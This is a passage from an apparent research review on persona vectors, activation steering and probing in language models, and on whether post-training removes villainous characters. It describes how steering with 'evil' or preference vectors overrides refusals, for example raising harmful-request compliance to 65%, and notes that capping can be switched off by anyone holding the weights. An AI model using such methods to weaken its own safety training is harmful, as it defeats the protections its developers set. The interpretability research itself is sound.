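The map locates characters, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them. Each character might have its own machinery, which the model switches on when it plays that character. Alternatively, the same parts might handle choosing, joking and lying for every character, with each character being a particular combination of settings. PCA can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a few numbers can locate every character even if the characters share no machinery. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophy paper, also cautions that a persona vector is a direction that experimenters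 construct from a contrast they chose, not a person.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's characters mostly share the same mechanisms. A network has limited capacity, so it can represent more characters if it reuses parts and reserves only a few directions for the differences between them. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the network must already have some way of producing that answer. The training gives access to it by moving activations along a persona vector, which Beckmann and Butlin describe as a gateway. This would also explain why steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the late ones, where the kind of answer is already determined.

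A model with information about dictators and dinner parties, and a general setting for malice, could put the dinner answer together when asked, without storing a complete set of villainous answers. The example therefore fits the idea that characters are built from shared parts at least as well as the idea that the network stores a separate villain.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that the map contains a few basins, which are regions that a model tends to enter and stay in. Their candidates are the assistant, the evil character, and a character they call Aura, who claims to be conscious. The case for the assistant is fairly good, because practical questions brought Qwen back to it. For the evil character, they cite a study by Ududec and others in which models that had become evil during a conversation were hard to bring back. Aura is the weakest candidate. If a model's position mostly follows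 the user's latest message, it may stay near Aura only because the user keeps talking about consciousness.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment of their own that bears on the difference between knowing a character and playing it. They replayed a conversation that turns Qwen into Aura, but capped the model's activations only while it was writing. Its answers stayed close to the assistant, as expected, but while it read the user's messages, its position on the axis was almost the same as without capping. They infer that Qwen uses the axis to represent the user when it reads and to set its own character when it writes. If so, a projection measured on the user's words would not predict which character will answer.

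The character must somehow persist while the model reads those messages. As a transformer processes text, it stores information about each token in the KV cache and uses it to process later tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers shifted the stored information for Qwen's own past answers slightly along the axis and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When they asked Qwen who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after it. On 12 other questions, a judge's score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. Qwen was apparently taking its character from its earlier activations as well as from the text. Both experiments used one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary.

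### One preference direction for different characters

A more direct test of whether characters share parts is to take something every character does and check whether the same direction is responsible each time. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for choosing between tasks. Beckmann and Butlin are both co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check of their hypothesis.

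The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks and asked it to complete one from each pair. From its choices, they calculated a utility for each task, a score that is higher for tasks the model chooses more often. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task's text, and called the direction given by the probe's weights the preference vector. For the default assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks that weren't used to train the probe.

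They then used prompts to have Gemma play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, since it liked many of the tasks that the assistant avoided. A probe that had only learned the assistant's tastes should therefore have predicted the sadist's choices slightly worse than chance. But when they applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations as the sadist, its predictions had a weak positive correlation of +0.24 with the sadist's own utilities. A similar improvement appeared for every pairing of the seven characters.

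The probe's scores also reversed. The researchers wrote a harmful and a harmless version of 500 tasks, each with an answer already filled in. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it was the sadist. The scores didn't reverse for a probe trained on another model's representation of the same text, so a description of the conversation probably isn't enough to explain the change. The probe's direction seems to represent something like "what the current character wants to do".

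Steering produced the clearest results. Gilg and colleagues added the assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. On average, the six characters chose a given task about 95% of the time when steering favored it and about 5% when steering opposed it. The sadist chose helpful tasks when steering favored them, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the character prompt.

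When the model wrote freely, the same push made the sadist more sadistic and the contrarian more contrarian, but it didn't make the assistant measurably more evil. However, it raised the assistant's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona latent produced villainous talk but hardly any extra compliance. Villainous talk and compliance with harmful requests may depend on different parts of a network, although a comparison between two models can't establish that.

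The sharing is only partial. When the researchers applied one character's probe to another character, its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the second character's utilities, but at 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. Much of what each probe learned was therefore specific to its own character. The weights of the seven probes also had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues correctly argue that probes with very different weights can read the same information, but the low figure gives little support to the idea of a single shared direction.

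The evidence for sharing was even weaker in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers fine-tuned it to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights as well as in a prompt. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Steering Qwen's choices didn't work either. Probes did transfer to fine-tuned characters in Llama-3.1-8B, including a malicious one, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent sharing. Small models may have to reuse parts that large ones can keep separate. The fine-tuning may also have created a new sadist in Qwen, in which case the result would tell us little about the characters Qwen learned in pre-training.

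### What removing one character would involve

If a model represented a villain with its own separate components, developers could in principle find and delete them. This is harder when characters share components. Suppose a model represents characters with eight scales, each set to either high or low, which allows 256 different characters. Deleting one scale would merge them into 128 pairs rather than remove any particular character. A con artist and a salesman who differ only in honesty would become the same character, which might be honest or dishonest depending on where the deletion left that scale.

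The same problem arises with real scales, which have more than two settings. Gemma's preference vector, for example, influences the choices of the sadist, the mathematician and the assistant. Deleting it might make the sadist less eager to do harm, but would probably also make the assistant less reluctant to do it.

Developers could instead leave the individual settings alone and block only the combination that makes up the villain. Activation capping is a crude version of this, because it blocks everything too far from the assistant. In the conversation where Qwen played a criminal, the capped model still accepted the role and kept the criminal's name, but it was much less willing to help with crimes and met harmful requests with ethical alternatives or refusals. However, anyone who has the weights can turn the capping off, and the criminal would presumably then return.

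Retraining could make a more lasting change if it affects the shared settings everywhere, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this is hard. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Training against a villain character might similarly remove it from conversations like those in the training data but leave it available in others.

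## Are some characters harder to bring back by steering than others?

Traits vary enormously in how much they respond to steering, but a weak response doesn't show that post-training deleted a character. Deletion could explain it, because a steering vector can strengthen a character that post-training only discouraged but can't restore one that is gone. The standard method may instead give a poor vector for the trait, or researchers may add a good vector at the wrong layer or strength. The model may also respond to the vector at first and then counteract it in later computation.

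### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen of the traits are generic, such as evil, humor and neuroticism. The others describe how a model behaves as a clinician, as a teacher of young children or as an agent working through tasks. They classed a trait as natural if the model already shows it strongly, and as steerable if steering brings it out. They called a trait "intractable" if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, or if the method yielded no usable vector.

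| Traits | Number | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Few traits resisted steering (one in Qwen3-8B and six in gpt-oss-20b, counting evil). Undesirable traits weren't especially resistant. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable, including over-intimacy and premature reassurance, and at least nine of those ten were steerable in each model. Zeng's team conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's trained defaults. Some of this follows from the scale, because a trait that already scores 95 by default can't rise by 10 points.

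The models differ most on generic traits, with 16 steerable in Qwen3-8B and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Resistance to steering accounts for only about half of this gap, because gpt-oss-20b also has four more natural traits than Qwen3-8B, meaning traits it shows without any steering. Zeng and colleagues suggest that post-training committed gpt-oss-20b more strongly for and against particular dispositions. That may be right, but the two models also differ in family and size, and gpt-oss-20b judged the answers from both models, including its own.

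Some of the results look like bad steering. For example, steering gpt-oss-20b toward humor lowered its humor score by 27 points. The gains are averages over at least five layers, including layers where steering hardly works, so a trait that responds strongly at one layer can have a low average. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changes the class of up to ten traits per model.

The audit has no random or shuffled vectors, as Zeng's team acknowledge, so it can't separate the effect of a trait from the effect of strong steering in any direction. This limitation matters most for harmful traits. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), strong steering toward a neutral persona made DeepSeek-R1 give unsafe output in 28.8% of tests, compared with an average of 21.7% for the other personas. The highest rate, 60%, came from a persona meant to be conscientious and agreeable.

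### "Evil" in gpt-oss-20b

Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, the standard method produced no vector for the trait. Zeng and colleagues instead tried a direction they had estimated in a related, less safe model. Steering with it raised the evil score of the unmodified gpt-oss-20b to 61.6 at the best setting.

The scores averaged 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 48.6, which would require every answer to score exactly 0 or 100. Most answers must therefore have been close to one end or the other rather than moderately evil, with very roughly six thoroughly evil answers for every four harmless ones.

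Despite the "intractable" label, then, steering along this direction could make the unmodified network give evil answers, which is support after an edit. The result is weaker evidence about where the direction came from, because further training had shaped the related model and quite different vectors can have the same effect on behavior. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also warns that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so the vector might work by weakening refusals instead of adding malice. That can't be the whole explanation if the questions were like the audit's example for this trait, which asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, because no assistant would refuse to answer that.

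The steered model still refused sometimes, and the refusals began in its written reasoning. It started toward a harmful answer, recognized this, and returned to its safety policy while the steering was still on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to consult such policies before answering. These refusals are the most direct evidence that later computation can counteract a steered character, although Zeng's team don't report how often they happened.

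### Self-interest and carelessness

The best-known case of apparent resistance to steering is in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted two vectors for each of the Big Five dimensions. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, out of 100.

| Trait | Unsteered | Steered (coefficient 1) | Gain | Steered (coefficient 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | +81.0 | 96.2 |
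| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | +39.6 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | +32.6 | 96.8 |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | +25.1 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | +18.1 | 79.5 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | +15.8 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | +5.1 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | +4.9 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | +0.5 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | +0.2 | 92.7 |

Scores for compassion, calm and dependability started near the maximum, so steering could hardly raise them. Self-interest started much lower but barely moved, while carelessness started lower still and rose almost to the maximum. Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training actively prevents antisocial traits but doesn't guard against carelessness. Judges from three companies agreed on the scores, so the difference isn't due to one grader's bias.

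The explanation is less certain. The paper defines "self-interested" as competitive, skeptical and direct, with a preference for personal goals and independence, and it's not obvious why safety training would oppose that more than carelessness. In the same paper, steering LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct toward this end of the scale, there labeled "antagonistic", scored 4.75 out of 5, about the same as carelessness at 4.80. The questions and the judge were different, but a general barrier against antisocial traits should have shown up in both models.

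The pattern in Qwen also looks more like the effect of a weak vector than of a barrier. If we treat the scores as rough percentages, each unit of steering from −1 to 2 multiplied the odds of a self-interested answer by 1.7 or 1.8. This is close to Bigelow's formula, in which each unit changes the log odds by a constant amount. At the same rate, the score would reach 50 at a coefficient between 4 and 5, if the text stayed coherent at that strength. For carelessness, by comparison, the first unit multiplied the odds by about 180.

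Layer choice matters too. When Feng's team steered at layer 20, carelessness scored 84.4, but it scored less than 18 at each of the other four layers they tried. Self-interest stayed below 11 at all five, though it could have a similarly narrow peak at an untested layer.

### Traits and whole characters

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Misaligned traits such as deception and power-seeking scored 71.3 with steering and 69.4 with a prompt. Public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Archetypes such as pirates also scored lower with steering (67.1) than with a prompt (88.7).

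Marie Curie is a useful control for the other results in this section. Llama could evidently play her, since a one-line prompt was enough, but steering failed to bring her out. If steering also fails to bring out a disfavored character, that failure can't show that post-training removed the character.

Bas and Novak argue that steering changes dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity needs. Their evidence for this division is mixed. They steered at only one layer, and the ranking changed in their search for the best steering strength, where archetypes peaked higher than misaligned traits. Steering also cut the coherence of the answers from about 88 to 49. Hallucination rose more than 60 points above the prompted level, but a model whose answers are becoming incoherent will make things up anyway, so part of that rise may come from the loss of coherence rather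 than from missing knowledge.

Still, we should be careful about extending the result from traits to characters, since a vector for "evil" supplies at most one part of a malicious adviser. Adding more vectors doesn't reliably help. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of generic traits, and in 40 pairs both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered alone. One of these pairs was evil and sycophancy, both of which a con artist needs. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits. A trait that the assistant already has doesn't depend on the vector in the same way, so the assistant's politeness and competence might persist alongside added malice better than a second added trait would.

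### Why a vector can fail

Some harmless traits are also hard to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) lists rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet among the least steerable traits in both models it tested. Safety training doesn't target rhyme, so something about the steering method must explain at least some of the failures.

One likely reason some characters are harder to bring back is noise in the examples used to build the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested 38 sets of paired answers in six models. For each set, they divided the squared distance between the two average activations by the total scatter around those averages. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well the resulting vector steered. In artificial data with a known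 true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. So a trait may be hard to steer because its examples differ in too many other ways for the average to isolate it.

Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success (a correlation of −0.045), but their measure left out the scatter, which probably explains much of the disagreement. They also found that vectors made from more examples tolerated stronger steering, as we'd expect if noise were the problem. Bhattarai and Alhanai, however, measured only changes in multiple-choice answers, and a vector that shifts those may have little effect on a conversation. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, where Big Five directions detected personality well and steered forced choices reliably but had limited influence on open-ended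 writing.

Testing too narrow a range of steering strengths can also hide an effect. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent, and measured it in units based on the distance between the two averages. With these settings, steering beat a standard personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, whereas some earlier studies had found prompting more effective. They built their vectors from first-person statements supplied to the models, so a model's reluctance to write such statements was less of an obstacle.

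Steering can strongly change what a model writes without making the model take on a character, as the paper's main example shows. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an essay on *Finding Nemo* with a sadism vector added for part of it. Marlin, the anxious father, became a manipulator who enjoyed his son's suffering. The model was writing about a sadist, as the essay format encouraged, and nothing in the passage was cruel to the user. A judge who scores text for sadism might count this as success, but we'd also expect it from a model that only knows what sadists are like.

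### Correction during the answer

Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before it answers, shows a milder version of the recovery in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain ordinary topics while they steered it with SAE latents for unrelated ones. In one test, they asked about probability while steering with a latent for body positions. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

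The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses but never restarted in 7,892 unsteered ones. Switching off 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate to 2.8%, while switching off random latents didn't reduce it. So part of the network counteracts the steering, but its measured effect is small. Four smaller models restarted and improved their answers less than 1% of the time.

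Detecting the mistake seems to depend largely on the text so far. When McKenzie's team gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did. This would help explain the behavior of gpt-oss-20b, which can process its own harmful reasoning before it answers. In *Persona Non Grata*, another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, recalled policies and corrected itself under steering more often than DeepSeek-R1 did, and it produced less unsafe output. Steering may therefore bring out a character more easily for a sentence than for a whole answer, particularly in models that reason at length.

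Visible correction doesn't explain the self-interest result well, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small and answered without a reasoning stage. Later layers could cancel a steering vector without this showing in the text, but none of these studies checked for that.

### Has any direction disappeared?

None of these results shows that post-training made a character impossible to bring back by steering. The closest case is the base model's "evil" vector in Apertus-8B, which lost most of its effect after post-training. But some effect remained, and steering at a different layer or with more strength might have increased it.

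Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a way to tell whether a concept is absent from a model's activations or present but inaccessible to an ordinary steering vector. Billa tested it only on questions with one-word answers, such as naming a country from its capital. If even a flexible, nonlinear probe can't recover the answer from the activations, the concept is absent and no steering will work. If the probe can recover the answer but the model's own output layer can't, the concept is present but an ordinary vector should fail. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the probe recovered more than 70% of answers for each of the five kinds of question, but steering there did nothing. Steering worked only in late layers, where the output layer could also read the answers.

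The test for absence is hard to apply to malice, because a probe will nearly always find a representation of it in an assistant that recognizes scams. Post-training might instead remove the connection between that representation and the assistant's own answers. To make a good case for this, researchers would need a steering vector that works in the base model but fails after post-training at every layer and at every strength that leaves the text coherent. They would also need to show that prompts fail, because steering can fail for a character, such as Marie Curie, that a prompt still brings back.

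## What do decoding and steering fail to prove?

Failed steering proves little about what a model can do, as the case of Marie Curie illustrates, but successful decoding and steering can also mislead. A probe may read a character from activations that the model never uses to speak as that character, and steering may produce villainous text through a mechanism that the model would never use without steering. Control experiments exist for most of these problems, but few studies of characters have run more than one or two.

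### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, so a high score may reflect the training more than the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo has no reason to represent these invented tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

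selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the probe with the hidden layer could have memorized nearly all of them. Its low selectivity doesn't show that it did, because selectivity measures how far memorization could explain a probe's accuracy, not how much of that accuracy is genuine.

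Something similar could happen with characters. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect villains, using 100 lines from each of 40 characters, half of them villains. The probe could recognize each character by topic, such as dragons or cricket, and memorize which ones are villains. To check for this, the researchers could label each character by coin flip and train a second probe on those labels. If the villain probe scores 95% on new lines by the same characters and the coin-flip probe scores 90%, memorization could account for most of the villain probe's success. A simple remedy is to test the villain probe on characters it has never seen, where memorized labels don't help.

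It is hard to choose a fair control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike language, because the best way to solve it is pure memorization. Newer controls stay closer to the real data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into its attempt to answer directly. Activations from earlier steps helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the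 other. An equivalent control for villains would shuffle labels among passages from the same genre.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This inference seems too strong for characters. A probe trained to identify villains could pass every test for memorization while only detecting insults, which heroes also use.

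### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe may correctly detect a property that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. But a probe trained on one of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was the same for a network trained on mixed tenses.

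Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander's team started a network of the same type with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. Post-training likewise starts with a network that already represents villains. If the training doesn't favor erasing that representation, a probe will still find it afterwards, whether or not the assistant uses it.

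A direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

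Deleting directions damages a network whatever they represent, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. (The figure is this high because BERT could see the word it was predicting.)

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words predicted after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
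|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly used parts of speech, because deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting grammatical relations did even more damage, but this is weaker evidence that BERT used them, because the deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 would leave very little information. Deleting phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could read them with about 84% accuracy. Across the properties, probe accuracy had no significant relationship with how much BERT relied on the information.

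The phrase result is weaker evidence of unused information than it is often taken to be. When Elazar's team hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. A deletion that does no harm therefore shows only that one layer doesn't need the information for one task. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

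Studies that locate characters by decoding are open to the same doubts. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) took 14 kinds of person, including a political liberal and a moral nihilist, and had three chat models read statements that each would or wouldn't agree with. The models' representations of the two sets of statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers, and in Llama 3 8B generally in the last layer. Cintas and colleagues rightly describe their findings as correlations, since the models only read the statements and never spoke as any of these people.

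Differences in wording probably explain much of the separation between statements about the five personality traits. The separation score (at most 1) was about 0.8 in Llama's last layer, but it was already between 0.50 and 0.64 near the start of the network, where little processing has happened. The layer where a character is easiest to decode may also come too late to affect what kind of answer the model gives, since steering works best in the middle layers.

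Decoding can also find content that doesn't appear in a model's answers. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful content could remain readable in a model's earlier layers even when its answer was safe. This means the safe answer wasn't due to ignorance, but it alone doesn't show that the model was close to giving the harmful answer, because refusing requires the same kind of knowledge.

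### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

The Big Five directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* detect personality well but barely affect open-ended writing. Their effect was fragile even on forced choices. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best, steering could move its choices from introverted to extroverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extroverted character, the model chose extroverted statements at every steering strength they tried. They couldn't use much stronger steering because it produced gibberish.

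This gap has a partly mathematical explanation. The researchers used regression to find the direction that best predicts a trait. Activations needn't move in that direction when the trait changes. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is extroversion plus informality, and the second is informality alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives extroversion, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But when a speaker becomes more extroverted, only the first number changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights raises the first number and lowers the second, which makes the text more formal as well as more extroverted.

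The difference between the two groups' averages would be (1, 0) here if both groups were equally informal, which is a good reason to compute persona vectors that way. Probe weights can also steer well, though. Gilg's preference vector consisted of probe weights, and it reversed Gemma's choices between tasks. So if a probe direction fails to bring out a character, a better vector may still do so.

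### Activations that no prompt produces

A more basic worry about steering is that it may put the network into states that no text could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this. Prompts are strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many of them, and each produces a single activation at a given layer and position. Together, these activations take up no volume in the continuous space of possible activations. If a network starts from random weights and has smooth activation functions, then even after training, adding a persona vector to one prompt's activation has zero probability of landing exactly on another's.

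The researchers also steered three small chat models with vectors for "evil" and for refusal, then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations. A search that tries every token at each position recovers the original prompt from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead, they usually got the original question back. In one example, the question was how to get ahead in a career. The steered model recommended sabotage, but the reconstructed question produced only advice about setting goals and building a network.

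The theorem is correct, but it only rules out prompts that reproduce a steered activation exactly. It builds on a result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation, so even adding a comma to a villainous prompt puts the model in a state that the original prompt can't reach. The theorem would also hold for a steering vector a billion times shorter than a persona vector, even though such a short vector would have no noticeable effect. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the more important question of whether a prompt can produce an activation close enough to cause the same behavior. Their token-by-token search only considers prompts as long as the original, so it couldn't have found the same question with "You are an evil AI" in front. Their other methods allow extra text and also failed to reproduce the steered activations, but no search can cover more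 than a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

They also object to the view that steering and examples in a prompt are two ways of changing the same belief, because steering reaches internal states that examples can't. This is less of a problem for Bigelow's formula than it sounds, because the formula predicts the probability of an answer, and two different internal states can give the same probability. But it means we can't treat steering as equivalent to a prompt that nobody has found yet.

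### Comparing steering with prompting

Researchers can measure how closely steering resembles prompting without demanding an exact match. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took answers that a model had written under a prompt encouraging some trait. They ran each answer through the model again with and without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is the push that the prompt gives at each token. They then measured the error in a steering method as

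error = ‖prompt's push − steering's push‖ / ‖prompt's push‖

An error of 0 means steering reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, and an error of 1 means it comes no closer than no steering. If a prompt moves an activation by one unit and steering moves it by three in the same direction, the error is 2. A vector can therefore point in exactly the right direction and still score worse than no steering.

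Steering Llama-3.2-3B for sycophancy at a single layer produced an error above 1 at that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. The mismatch arises partly because prompts push hard on some tokens and barely affect others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally on all of them. So the objection about unnatural states holds for the standard method, at least at the layer where researchers apply the vector. But later layers, which are closer to the model's output, partly correct the mismatch.

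Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering methods to reproduce a prompt's effect on activations, with a strength that depends on each token's activation. When they steered at every layer, the steered activations from layer 10 onward were closer to the prompted ones than activations from two equivalent prompts were to each other. The trained method also produced much stronger traits than ordinary persona vectors when both were applied at a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, with coherence held at 80 out of 100, the average score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination was 98.8 with the trained method and 49.8 with ordinary persona vectors. Weak results from ordinary persona vectors may therefore greatly understate what steering can do, and they are poor evidence that a character is gone.

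In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) changed the question that six models answered about the same texts or images, for example from the topic of a story to its emotion, and looked for the simplest operation that turned one set of activations into the other. Adding a constant vector, together with rotating and scaling all the activations in the same way, explained much of the change, so adding a vector does resemble part of what prompts do. However, to nearly reproduce how the new prompt organized the activations, they needed an operation that also mixes the dimensions with one another, which no single vector can do. These prompts changed the task, and a change of character might work differently.

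### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose steering does work, and in a natural way. It still may not identify the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in scores ≈ α · J · v

where v is the vector, α is its strength, and J is a table of how much each score changes with each number in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, then J · v₀ = 0, and v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. In the invented example with three numbers per activation, the villain vector was (2, 0, −1). If the later layers ignore the middle number, (2, 5, −1) steers the model identically, although it points in a very different direction.

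They tested this with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and researchers usually regard anything under 0.2 as negligible.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered vector still contains all of the original one. The test shows that adding a second vector does little harm, but not that a different direction would have the same effect. The outputs also differed, although the classifiers that judged formality didn't detect the change. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9.

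Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector did, but this would be expected even if every direction mattered equally. Two perpendicular vectors of length one are √2 apart, so adding a perpendicular vector should cause about 71% as much change as a replacement. The measured ratio was between 67% and 73% for Qwen. It was lower for Llama, between 47% and 68%, which suggests that some directions matter less.

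Their better experiment compares vectors computed from averages with vectors computed by PCA. The cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors had similar effects on every trait. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions. This is surprising, and it may mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, which would also make their effects similar.

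The mathematical point holds even if the experiments are weak. It counts against claims that a particular direction is the model's representation of evil, or that this exact direction survived post-training. The model could still be able to write as a villain after an edit, because many different vectors could bring out the same real ability. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering works, but they question what it shows about representation.

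### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also work through a part of the network that ordinary text never activates, a problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in 2023. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the model reads villainous text and 0 otherwise, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every text anyone has tried, but if it rose above 0.3, the later layers would make the model write malicious text.

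The direction (1, 1) combines two numbers in the activation. One tracks villainous text but has no effect on behavior, while the other can make the model malicious but doesn't normally change with villainous text. Villainous text projects further onto this direction than other text does, so the direction works as a probe. Adding a unit vector along it to an ordinary activation of (0, 0) gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the second number and makes the model malicious. The direction can therefore be both decoded and used for steering, even though the steering works through a pathway that was dormant until then.

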